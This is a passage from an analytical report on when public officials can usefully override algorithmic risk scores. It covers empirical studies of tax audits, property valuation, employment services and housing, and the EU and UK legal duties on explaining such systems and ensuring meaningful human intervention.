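An innocent address change is a reason to distrust the flag only if the address change caused the flag. An official who doesn't know that the model uses address changes may see that the move was harmless and still assume that something else caused the flag. She would then check all 800 claims, and her knowledge of the claimants would make no difference.

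She could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose another 400 flagged claimants had moved for innocent reasons, but the model flagged them because of inconsistent income records, and 30% of their claims are wrong. If officials dismissed every flagged claim from someone who had moved for innocent reasons, they would dismiss 1,200 claims and miss 160 errors instead of 40. Precision among the remaining 2,800 would still be 30%, so a manager who watched only that figure would not notice the 120 extra missed errors.

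A general explanation should therefore say roughly how much weight the model gives an address change, as well as that the model uses it. If officials know that a recent move is enough to push an otherwise ordinary claim over the cutoff, they can look for claims with a move and no other warning sign. This works fairly well for a model that adds up a few features. With a complicated model, officials may need a case explanation to pick out the 800.

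Officials also need to know which facts the model leaves out, because otherwise they may count the same fact twice. The Austrian equation already lowers the estimated job chances of women with care duties, so a counsellor who lowers a mother's estimate again because she has a young child adds no information.

The table below sets out how far an explanation can go towards each condition.

| What useful discretion needs | What an explanation can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
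|---|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge | A list of what the model lacks, so officials know what to look for | The facts, from the file, a conversation or experience |
| A sense of when it matters | Which data raise a score, by how much, and how often flags are right | Feedback on earlier overrides, and the agency's view of how serious a missed error is |
| Authority | A statement of the overrides that the rules allow | The permission itself |
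| Time | Perhaps a quicker reading of each flag | Staff and manageable caseloads |
| Incentive | Very little | The way managers treat missed errors and needless checks |

In this example, incentives could easily keep a good explanation from changing what the official does. One in 20 dismissals is a mistake, which a later audit could trace to the official who made it. The other 19 spare a claimant some trouble, but the official probably gets no credit for them, so even one who understands the model perfectly might still check every claim. Authority matters too, and the legal idea of meaningful human intervention includes the power to change the outcome.

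### Tax inspectors who chose better than a score

Whether officials have useful knowledge is an empirical question, and there is good evidence that some tax inspectors in Senegal do. Until 2017, inspectors chose all firms for case audits at their own discretion, with a few rules of thumb such as avoiding firms with low turnover or a recent audit. From 2018, some firms were selected by risk score instead. In *How to target enforcement at scale?*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) built the score from discrepancies between a firm's declarations and outside records, such as customs data or payments from the state, and from reported figures that were out of line with those of comparable firms. Within each group of comparable firms, those with the highest scores went into the audit programme.

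The experiment covered about half the audit programme in the participating tax centres. For full audits, in which a team visits the firm, tax units chose half the cases and the other half were selected by risk score. For desk audits, which one inspector carries out from the office, the inspector chose 45% of the cases, another 45% were selected by risk score, and the researchers drew the last 10% at random.

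In the latest version of the results, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm had selected. The algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion than the inspectors' own, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The 47% shortfall replaces the 89% given in an earlier abstract by Bachas and colleagues, which also reported an 18-point gap in audits carried out. The algorithm's audits found about a ninth as much evasion as the inspectors' audits on the old figure, and a little over half as much on the new one. Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) also give the lower figure in the abstract published with their code, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. Neither abstract explains the change. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms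 and Bureaucrats*, reran the code for the World Bank and reproduced every result in the main part of the paper and ten randomly chosen results from the appendix. Their check makes a coding error in the final numbers less likely, but it did not assess the study's design.

Older versions found less of a difference. In 2022 Bachas and colleagues reported statistically equivalent payments under the two methods, and the abstract of a talk by Brockmeyer also describes the amounts of evasion as similar. The estimate went from roughly no difference to 89% and then to 47%. None of these versions found that the algorithm's audits detected more evasion. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that the score did not outperform the inspectors, but the size of the inspectors' advantage is much less certain.

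It is also unclear what the advantage consists of. The same inspectors carried out both kinds of audit, and they may have worked harder on the firms they had picked themselves. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2021), in *How to target enforcement at scale?*, note that inspectors receive a share of the fines, hold office for life and have considerable autonomy. Their superiors pressed them to treat all cases equally but could not change their pay. If inspectors opened fewer of the cases the algorithm selected, and perhaps put less effort into them, they would have found less evasion there even if those firms evaded just as much. An inspector who leaves a file unopened is in practice exercising discretion, and it is hard to know whether she thought the case was poor or just disliked having it assigned to her. According to Brockmeyer's abstract, observable differences between the cases cannot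 explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the audits the algorithm selected.

Part of the advantage may also come from firm size. In the 2022 version, the firms that inspectors chose reported revenues 50% to 80% larger than those selected using the score. A large firm yields more money for the same rate of evasion, but a designer could easily make an algorithm favour large firms, so this part of the advantage would not be evidence that inspectors had private knowledge. However, Bachas and colleagues now estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately, which suggests that the inspectors knew more than just that large firms owe more tax.

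In the experiment's 2022 results, the score was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion at firms for which the tax office had third-party data, and less likely at firms for which it had none. The office had such data for only about 28% of taxpayers. This pattern would be expected if inspectors' knowledge matters most where records are sparse, but the main estimates have changed so much since 2022 that this result also needs some caution.

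Evidence from India supports this. According to Bachas and colleagues, Duflo and co-authors found in 2018 that environmental inspections chosen by the regulator did better than inspections of randomly chosen firms, so officials there evidently knew something about whom to inspect. However, random selection is a much weaker benchmark than a risk score.

### What happened when inspectors received risk information

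The Senegalese experiment also tested a kind of explanation. The researchers randomly chose some of the desk audits, whether selected by the inspector, the score or chance, and gave the inspector the most important compliance risks that the score had detected at the firm, along with the detailed third-party data on it.

The information did not significantly improve what the audits yielded, but it led inspectors to start more of these audits, according to the 2022 version, and to complete more of them, according to the 2021 version. Both increases come from the versions with the older estimates.

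The information plausibly saved inspectors effort. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018) had listed linking a taxpayer's data across sources as a common problem for tax administrations in sub-Saharan Africa. Inspectors who got the data ready-made had less of this work to do, which eased the time condition. Their incentives didn't change, and presumably neither did what they already knew about the firm.

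We can learn fairly little about general explanations from this result. Inspectors received an explanation of each firm's case, together with new data, so the design cannot separate the effect of knowing why the score was high from the effect of having the customs records. The formula was explicit and used indicators that inspectors could easily understand, partly so that they could explain the risks to taxpayers. But the experiment used the same formula throughout and did not compare it with an opaque one. It therefore shows that a transparent score can do worse than officials, but not whether the transparency helped them.

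### Officials who did worse than an algorithm

A second experiment with Senegal's tax administration had the opposite result. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) studied a property tax census in Dakar that covered over 41,600 properties. The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods into two equal groups. In one group, officials judged each property's value in the field, as was normal practice. In the other, an algorithm predicted the value from satellite images and from features that officials recorded. A second algorithm, also applied to this group, used only location and built area, with no input from officials.

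As a benchmark, certified assessors valued 2,289 of the properties. Compared with officials' judgement, the first algorithm reduced the average gap between the tax-roll value and the assessors' value by 45%, and the algorithm without any input from officials reduced it by 56%. The algorithm without input did better because officials had entered some property features wrongly, so even the limited discretion to describe a building made the valuations worse.

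Officials undervalued most properties, especially expensive ones. Their valuations produced an effective tax rate of 3.8% for the cheapest fifth of properties and 1.7% for the most expensive fifth, compared with the 4.4% and 8.6% that the tax code implied. Without officials' input, the algorithm raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 6.6%.

The low valuations of expensive houses seem to have arisen mainly because officials didn't know what such property was worth, and partly because they sympathised with pensioners. To test whether owners had bribed officials, Knebelmann and colleagues asked officials to value properties from photographs. Officials still undervalued the expensive ones, although they had nothing to gain. They also valued the same property 31% lower when the description said that the owner was retired. Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that neither more training and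 experience nor tighter selection of officials would have helped much. Explaining the algorithm would probably not have helped much either, because it would not have taught officials what expensive property was worth.

Officials kept some advantage over the algorithm on the cheapest properties, which they were less likely to overvalue. The gap between officials and the algorithm was much smaller when officials met the owner or when the property was rented. If the government wants to avoid overtaxing poor owners, the paper suggests leaving the cheapest fifth of properties to officials and using the algorithm for the rest.

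The study covered property values, not risk scores for people, and it compared officials with an algorithm rather than asking them to review its output. The benchmark may also favour the algorithm, which the researchers calibrated on 4,916 valuations by the same kind of assessor. They tested the algorithm on properties left out of the calibration, and also recalibrated it on values from their own surveys. The recalibrated versions predicted less well but still beat officials.

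The Swedish public employment service is a closer example of officials receiving a score they may depart from. Its statistical tool predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommends either independent job search or a programme, such as coaching or training. A caseworker then meets the jobseeker remotely and decides. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) uses records from 2022 to compare the results of these decisions with what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the tool. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing whom they will meet, so differences between caseworkers' results are unlikely to come from differences between their clients.

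Rambjer first looked at whether help went to those who needed it most. Suppose two caseworkers each send 40 of 100 jobseekers to a programme. The one who picks the people least able to find work alone will leave 60 who do comparatively well. So when caseworkers send the same share to programmes, a higher employment rate among the remaining jobseekers means better targeting of need. Caseworkers' choices led to a rate 1.3 percentage points, or 2.2%, lower than the tool's, which implies about 58% rather than 59%. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool. The comparison relies on an estimate, because nobody followed the tool in every case.

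Rambjer also found that departures from the recommendations lowered employment overall. If caseworkers accepted the small difference of one person in 100 in order to send people to programmes that would benefit them more, that benefit did not show up in overall employment. The tool recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers sent more native Swedes to programmes than the tool recommended, which partly corrected this. Employment among natives then fell, while employment among immigrants did not change.

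Poor prediction seems to be only part of the explanation. Caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected a recommended programme, and some wrote that the jobseeker had a high chance of finding work. These jobseekers did find work more often than a random selection would have. The tool can presumably do better than random selection too, but the result suggests that caseworkers could judge job prospects to some degree and often had aims other than predicting them.

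### What accounts for the difference?

Knebelmann and colleagues describe the tax officials in the audit study as highly skilled. The officials in the property census had less training and lower pay than certified assessors, and the experiment with photographs suggests that they lacked the knowledge the task needed. Swedish caseworkers in the central offices meet jobseekers remotely, and any later meeting is likely to be with a different caseworker, so they have little chance to learn much about a person that isn't already in the database.

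The algorithms were also based on different information, as Knebelmann and colleagues point out. For the property census, the researchers had thousands of professional valuations that measured exactly what the government wanted to know. Nobody had a comparable list of Senegalese firms that evaded tax, so the audit score relied on warning signs recommended by international practice. The result may be different where past audits are good enough to train a model. The International Growth Centre (IGC) cites research from Italy in which replacing the least productive 10% of audits with cases chosen by a trained algorithm raised detected evasion by 38%. The proposal kept the inspectors' choices for the other 90%.

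Comparisons between countries and tasks can't separate these explanations, because so much else differs. The comparisons within each Senegalese study are more convincing, since they involve the same officials and the same algorithm. In both studies, officials did relatively well where data were scarce and they had some local knowledge. These cases were firms with no third-party records, and cheap properties whose owners the officials had met. An agency deciding where to encourage overrides could start by identifying the cases on which its model has the least information.

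The Swedish result also concerns the tool's purpose. Rambjer points out that the employment service has two aims, to help those at the highest risk of long-term unemployment and to raise employment overall. A prediction of who will stay unemployed serves both aims only if the people at highest risk also gain the most from a programme. If some of them would gain little, a caseworker could do better than a perfectly accurate score by giving the help to others. Caseworkers in 2022 had this opportunity but on average did not manage to use it. They could not have learned from the tool's weights who benefits from coaching, because the tool did not estimate that.

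### Whose aims should the official follow?

An official who overrides a risk score may be correcting the model or disagreeing with the agency, and the two may look the same in the records. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) analyses this by distinguishing two roles. A strategic decision-maker, such as a minister or the head of an employment service, chooses the algorithm to achieve a social goal. A practical decision-maker, the official, decides what happens to each person.

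Tschiatschek and colleagues observe that if officials can override recommendations freely, the strategic decision-maker has no control over which goals the system achieves, because officials can substitute any policy they like. Limiting overrides does not entirely solve this. Their paper proves that even when officials may change only a fixed share of recommendations, the strategic decision-maker in some situations picks the wrong algorithm by ignoring what officials will do with it.

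The benefit agency could run into this problem. Suppose it can buy a second model whose 4,000 flags include 1,100 wrong claims instead of 1,000. Suppose also that officials may dismiss a fifth of the flags, and with the new model they dismiss 800 that make no sense to them, 200 of which are on wrong claims. The agency then finds 900 wrong claims, fewer than the 960 it found with the old model, whose use of address changes the officials understood.

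Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that the strategic decision-maker could choose the algorithm that performs best under the worst decisions officials might make. That seems too pessimistic for an agency with competent staff, but it is a reasonable way to find out how much harm overrides could do. In their experiment on a standard machine-learning dataset, a limited number of overrides could significantly change the result. The experiment simulated a decision process without caseworkers, so it shows what could happen rather than what officials tend to do.

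Their argument implies that an explanation of the system should state its aim and how to weigh that aim against others. An official who could predict perfectly who will find work would still not know whom to send on a course unless she also knew the agency's aim. That might be to maximise employment, or to improve the qualifications of a particular group even if employment ends up lower. Officials who each see a few dozen people also cannot tell whether their decisions together meet a national target. If the agency has not decided on its aims and their relative weight, officials will decide for themselves, probably in different ways.

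Some would object that this turns officials into instruments of whoever bought the algorithm. Lipsky's frontline workers were valuable partly because they noticed when a policy caused harm its designers had not expected. But an official can openly object to a policy only if she knows what it is. Her managers can answer her if she records that she rejected a recommendation because she disagrees with the priority, but they will be misled about the model if she records instead that she expects the jobseeker to find work soon.

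### When overrides are limited

Officials can rarely override a risk score as often as they like. A manager may ask questions after the tenth dismissal in a month, or an alternative service may have only a few places. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats overrides as a limited budget and works out how an official should use them.

In their model two households arrive in each period and there is one place in a housing programme. The default rule gives it to the more vulnerable household. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the caseworker can override the rule. The gain from doing so in period t is

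Δₜ = max(0, benefit to the less vulnerable household − benefit to the more vulnerable household)

The caseworker has K overrides for T periods. Using one now means that she won't have it later, so she should override only if the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping it. With τ periods and k overrides left, that value is

threshold = V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

where V is the total welfare she can expect from that point on. In the simplest case she has one override and two periods left. She should use it now if the gain is at least the average gain she could expect in the last period, counting the half of all periods in which there is nothing to gain.

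Suppose overriding would bring a benefit half the time, and these benefits follow an exponential distribution with an average of one unit, so most are modest and larger ones are increasingly rare. With one period left, the caseworker should override whenever there is any gain, which is half the time. With two periods left, she should override only when the gain exceeds 0.5 units, which happens about 30% of the time. With three left, the threshold rises to about 0.8 units, and she should override about 22% of the time.

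These percentages stay the same whether the average benefit is ten units or a hundred. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of distributions, the rate at which an ideal official overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of benefits and not on its scale. She should wait for rare cases if they bring enormous gains, for example because housing averts an imminent danger, but override early and routinely if the gains are all fairly similar. A low override rate can therefore be consistent with good judgement about high stakes, so an agency can't infer from the rate alone that officials are too deferential.

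Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers there directed more of their overrides to a type of housing after people had recently moved out of it, as the model would predict if free places make overrides easier. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. Pokharel and colleagues treat these patterns as descriptive, since staffing and intake schedules could also produce them. The researchers used decision trees to infer a default rule from past assignments and counted departures from it as overrides. The caseworkers were therefore not necessarily responding to an algorithm, and some overrides may just be cases that the inferred rule got wrong.

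The model also assumes that officials correctly see the gain from each override, which real officials often can't. When they can't, knowledge of the score becomes more valuable as overrides become scarcer. Suppose the benefit agency's officials may dismiss only 400 flagged claims. If they pick them at random, they avoid 300 needless checks and miss 100 errors. If they know about the address changes and use all 400 dismissals on claims with innocent ones, they avoid about 380 needless checks and miss about 20 errors.

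## What does the law say officials must understand?

Officials can override a risk score only if the rules let them, and European law increasingly covers what they need to know to do so properly. Under three easily confused duties, an agency may have to inform the person it scores, give that person reasons for its decision, or equip the official who oversees the system. The duty to inform can include a general explanation before any decision, but the claimant or jobseeker receives it. Only the duty to equip overseers directly requires an agency to explain a system to its officials beforehand. That duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the public uses it covers.

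| Duty | Who receives the information | When | What it covers | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform the person affected | The claimant, jobseeker or taxpayer | Partly before the decision, partly on request afterwards | How the system uses personal data, and with what consequences | GDPR Articles 13 to 15; AI Act Article 86 |
| Give reasons | The person affected, and any court that reviews the decision | With the decision | The facts and the law behind the decision | National administrative law |
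| Equip the overseer | The official | Before and during use | What the system can and cannot do, how to read its output and how to override it | AI Act Articles 13, 14 and 26 |

### When does a score count as the decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Since a December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, an agency cannot safely assume that the article does not apply just because an official makes the final decision.

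The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the result to banks. The banks made the final decisions, but they almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. If the court had ruled otherwise, the bureau could have refused to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how the bureau had calculated it. An official who receives a number from a system that nobody has explained to her is in much the same position as the bank.

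The judgment soon affected AMS, whose counsellors were to use its model from January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority had banned the system from that date unless AMS could show a proper legal basis. The authority argued that the law authorising AMS to process data was too general for profiling, and that counsellors might in some cases rely on the score alone. AMS's internal guidelines gave counsellors the final decision, but the authority did not think anyone could enforce such guidelines against AMS.

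The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020. It relied on the guidelines and AMS's training, which required counsellors to discuss the result with the client, record any disagreement and then decide for themselves. The authority had objected that counsellors with shorter appointments would routinely adopt the score. The court treated this as a question of whether AMS enforced its own rules, not whether the system was lawful.

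Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), set aside the lower court's ruling. It accepted that the guidelines and training might show that counsellors would not assign clients to groups solely because of the score. But the score could still be decisive, even if counsellors formally had the final say. The lower court had not established which other factors counsellors would consider, how much these would count, or exactly how they would use the result, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back for it to do so.

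On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that counsellors kept full authority to decide and could use additional information to override the score. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had already deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million, and that its head said it would not revive the project.

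The ruling is encouraging for agencies that train their officials and let them depart from a score. It is weaker evidence that this training and discretion work, because AMS never made the system compulsory. The court therefore cannot have had records of counsellors using it nationwide, and presumably judged mainly what AMS had planned.

The litigation also shows that Article 22 is concerned more with how much a score influences decisions than with whether officials understand it. Suppose a counsellor understands the score perfectly, considers every client carefully, and agrees with the score 97 times out of 100 because the model is good. A colleague who never looks beyond the score would have a similar record. Training helps the agency's case only as far as it helps to show that counsellors weigh other things too. Teaching officials to trust a good model could even increase the score's influence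 and bring the agency closer to what the article prohibits.

For benefit and tax offices, it is also unclear which step counts as the decision. The invented benefit agency checks every one of the 4,000 claims its model flags, so the model effectively decides who faces a check. If being checked affects claimants significantly, the automated decision has already happened by the time an official opens the file, and she cannot undo it however careful she is. The French ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, raises this problem in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), which discusses the risk scores that family allowance funds give to recipients. The ombudsman asks what should happen when one fully automated stage plays a decisive part in a longer process, and finds that the law's focus on the final decision may be inadequate.

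### What the scored person can find out

If a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 require the agency to tell people that it makes automated decisions and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the agency collects the data from the person, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later. Wachter and colleagues argued that these provisions did not give people a right to have a specific decision explained.

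In February 2025 the Court of Justice took a more generous view in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the company's automated assessment. The court held that the customer could ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

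An adequate answer for the invented Austrian jobseeker with a young child might be that she would have been in the high group if she had no care duties. This is a case explanation, and her counsellor would learn little from it about the next client.

The Dutch data protection authority would add a general explanation. Its draft guidelines of April 2026, as summarised in Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), distinguish general from specific explanations in nearly the same way as the technical literature. A general explanation describes the decision process, including all the categories of personal data the organisation may use and the overall weight of each factor. The organisation should always provide it without being asked, usually before the decision, for example when someone fills in an application form. A specific explanation covers the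 person's own data, the weights in their case and intermediate results such as scores. The organisation should provide it on request.

The draft would therefore give an applicant roughly the general explanation that a caseworker needs. But it covers only fully automated decisions, and the GDPR gives no matching right to a caseworker who uses a score every day. The applicant also needs less explanation than the caseworker in some respects, since she can challenge a mistake in her own data without knowing how often the system's flags are right.

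Agencies that look for fraud have a reason to tell applicants less, because a full explanation could help people game the system. According to Hogan Lovells, the Dutch draft allows this only if the organisation can point to a concrete risk, and the organisation must still explain what it can and say why it is withholding the rest. That risk does not justify withholding the same information from the officials who have to interpret the flags.

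When a system only supports an official, Article 22 of the GDPR is less likely to apply the more meaningfully the official takes part in the decision. The claimant's right under the GDPR to learn how the system works then becomes weaker. French administrative law avoids this problem by covering algorithms that only contribute to a decision. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, list what a French agency must disclose: how and to what extent the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, the parameters, and the operations it performed. To disclose the extent of the algorithm's contribution, the agency has to know what its officials do with the result.

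Article 86 of the EU's AI Act similarly gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision with a significant adverse effect on them, and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies even if an official made the decision, but only after it has been made and only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

### Are ordinary reasons enough?

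Administrative law required agencies to justify their decisions long before they used computers to score people. Denmark and Germany have general duties to give reasons, while France and the UK rely more on specific statutes and on case law. The reasons usually have to state the main facts and the legal grounds, so that the person affected can understand the decision and a court can review it.

Some legal scholars argue that this duty is sufficient for decisions made with the help of an algorithm, and that no special standard of transparency is needed. They distinguish a legal explanation, which connects the facts of a case to a rule, from a causal explanation of how the decision came about. Under Danish law, for example, municipalities compensate parents who lose earnings because they care for a seriously ill child at home. If a municipality refuses because the child is not ill enough, it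 must explain why the illness falls outside the statutory category. Nobody expects it to describe what went on in the caseworker's brain, and these scholars see no more reason to demand a description of an algorithm's weights, which would not tell a parent why she was not legally entitled to the money.

They add that a single standard keeps the agency fully responsible for its decisions, however it produces them. In one of their proposals, a person and an algorithm each draft a decision, and a senior official chooses between the drafts without being told which is which. The official has to judge whether a draft is legally sound, but doesn't need to understand the model.

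This is convincing for the decisions they mainly have in mind, in which officials apply a statute to written facts and look to similar past cases, but less so for risk scores. An official at the invented benefit agency can give sound legal reasons for correcting each of the 1,000 wrong claims without knowing why the model flagged them. The 3,000 claimants whose claims were correct may never receive a decision that anyone has to justify. If the model flagged them for a bad reason, such as an irrelevant change of address, the agency's written reasons would not show it.

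In 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down System Risk Indication, the Dutch government's file-linking arrangement. Kastanas and Pavlidis note that the court objected to the lack of transparency and safeguards in the system itself. A well-reasoned decision at the end of an investigation would not have answered that objection.

The duty to give reasons can still indirectly require officials to understand a score. Danish law requires reasons to be truthful. A counsellor who refuses someone a course mainly because of a low predicted chance of finding a job cannot truthfully cite only other grounds, and she can hardly defend the prediction if nobody has told her what it measures. But this indirect requirement arises only in individual decisions that the score affected. It does not oblige an agency to brief its staff before they start.

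### What the AI Act requires for officials

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring such a briefing. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems and fall on both the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it, here the public agency.

Article 13 requires providers to design a system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover matters such as the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The one-page example for an Austrian counsellor contains much the same facts. But the instructions go to the agency, and a technical manual kept in the IT department would not help the official who has to act on a score.

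Article 26 deals with that person. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Under Article 14, the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables these people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
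- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system.

An official could not learn a system's limitations from the reasons for a single score, so these provisions effectively require some general explanation before she relies on the system. They don't prescribe the form of that explanation or require the agency to test whether officials have understood it. The Act does not favour general explanations over case explanations, since a case explanation may also be one of the tools that help an official to interpret the output.

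It is also not entirely clear which officials must receive the training. An agency could assign oversight to a small central team that watches for faults in the whole system. The Defender of Rights distinguishes this from control over individual decisions, and the Act's wording covers parts of both. A central team cannot easily decide whether to disregard an individual jobseeker's score, so the better reading is that counsellors with the power to override scores count as overseers and need the training, though an agency that trained only the central team might dispute this.

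### Which profiling systems are high-risk?

The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This clearly includes a model that helps decide benefit claims. Whether it includes a model that only selects claims for audit is more debatable, though the model's flags may lead to a reduced benefit. Profiling of jobseekers does not fit the entries on employment well, because these concern recruitment and the management of workers. It may still be high-risk if a counsellor's support is an essential public service. Child welfare screening raises a similar question.

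Tax offices' systems are mostly outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. A score that selects tax returns for an ordinary case audit would therefore usually not be subject to the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26, even if it were technically identical to a benefit agency's score. The GDPR would still apply if the score used personal data.

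Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. A benefit agency therefore can't claim the exemption by arguing that its risk score only prepares an official's assessment. The profiling rule applies only to listed systems, so it makes no difference to the tax office, whose system is not listed. Kastanas and Pavlidis criticise this asymmetry, since the Act can exempt listed systems that turn out to be harmless but does not automatically cover unlisted ones with severe effects.

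The Act's definition of an AI system creates another gap. It excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude some uses of logistic regression. An agency with a model like the Austrian one could therefore argue that the Act does not apply. That would be strange, because officials need the same information whichever method produced the score.

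The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. Before an agency first uses a listed system, Article 27 will require it to assess the effects on fundamental rights and to describe in that assessment how people will oversee the system. The agency would then at least have to write down what it expects of officials before they see any scores.

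The EU has a separate proposal to amend the GDPR. In its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) expected negotiations on it to take at least two to three years, so agencies should base their plans on the current Article 22.

### What makes human intervention meaningful?

A person's involvement keeps a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a formality. A French case suggests how easily it becomes one. The Defender of Rights investigated a complaint about Affelnet, a platform that uses points to allocate pupils to upper secondary schools. Regional education directors are responsible for the decisions, and a committee assists them. In 2021, one pupil was refused all her choices because the system had recorded 0.000 points for her school assessments. Her parents, who knew she had good grades, asked for the data and discovered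 the mistake.

The education authority replied that a zero could mean a pupil had been exempt or absent. But this would be so unusual that anyone who looked at the file should have checked it, and the authority supplied no evidence that the committee had been involved. The Defender of Rights concluded that the decision had been entirely automatic, and suspects that many other decisions are too. The conclusion about this pupil seems sound, but the wider suspicion rests on what the investigation revealed about the procedure, since this was the only complaint of its kind.

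An explanation of the points system would have helped an official see that the zero was suspicious, but only if she had opened the file. University admissions show why officials may not open each file. French universities may use an algorithm to help rank applicants, and the Constitutional Council approved this on the understanding that an admissions board also assesses each application. In 2018 Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne received 14,777 applications for its law degree. Boards have about a month to rank applications, so with 20 working days they would have to assess nearly 740 a day. These systems rank or allocate people rather than predict a risk, but officials who review thousands of risk scores would face the same problem.

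The Defender of Rights concludes that an official who always presses "confirm" without thinking about the result has not intervened. To intervene, an official needs the authority to change the result and the practical and intellectual means to review it. The report cites two further conditions from the legal scholar Winston Maxwell: the official must know how the algorithm works and where its limits are, and must consider whether the case is atypical. The first condition in effect requires a general explanation. The second depends on that explanation, because an official can only recognise an atypical case if she knows what the model treats as typical.

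Because intervention is so hard to verify, the report proposes a fallback based on the work of legal scholar Liane Huttner. The test would be whether the algorithm's result could be applied directly, regardless of what the official did. If the result were clear, precise and complete enough to supply the whole content of a decision, the rules for fully automated decisions would apply. A 65% chance of finding work would probably not qualify on its own, because someone must still decide what follows from it. Placement in the Austrian high group might qualify, because the cutoff determines the outcome unless a counsellor intervenes. This test is easier to apply than one based on an official's state of mind, but it would not distinguish careful counsellors from careless ones.

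Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision is the result of profiling. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count. The definition doesn't mention what the official understands, though it is hard to see how she could be meaningfully involved if she understood nothing.

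Whether a decision counts as automated matters less in the UK than in the EU, because the UK now permits most significant automated decisions that do not use sensitive data. The agency must inform people about such decisions, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. A UK agency whose officials merely approve scores might therefore do better to admit that its decisions are automated and offer these safeguards.

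The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention in 2025. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), it gives organisations examples and questions about five factors: people, technology, design, process and governance. An agency that briefed its officials well but gave them a confusing screen or too many cases would have addressed only some of these factors.

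The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further on one point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It recommends that where officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the system is operating autonomously and arrange oversight accordingly. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, but the EDPS offers it as practical advice, not an interpretation of the law.

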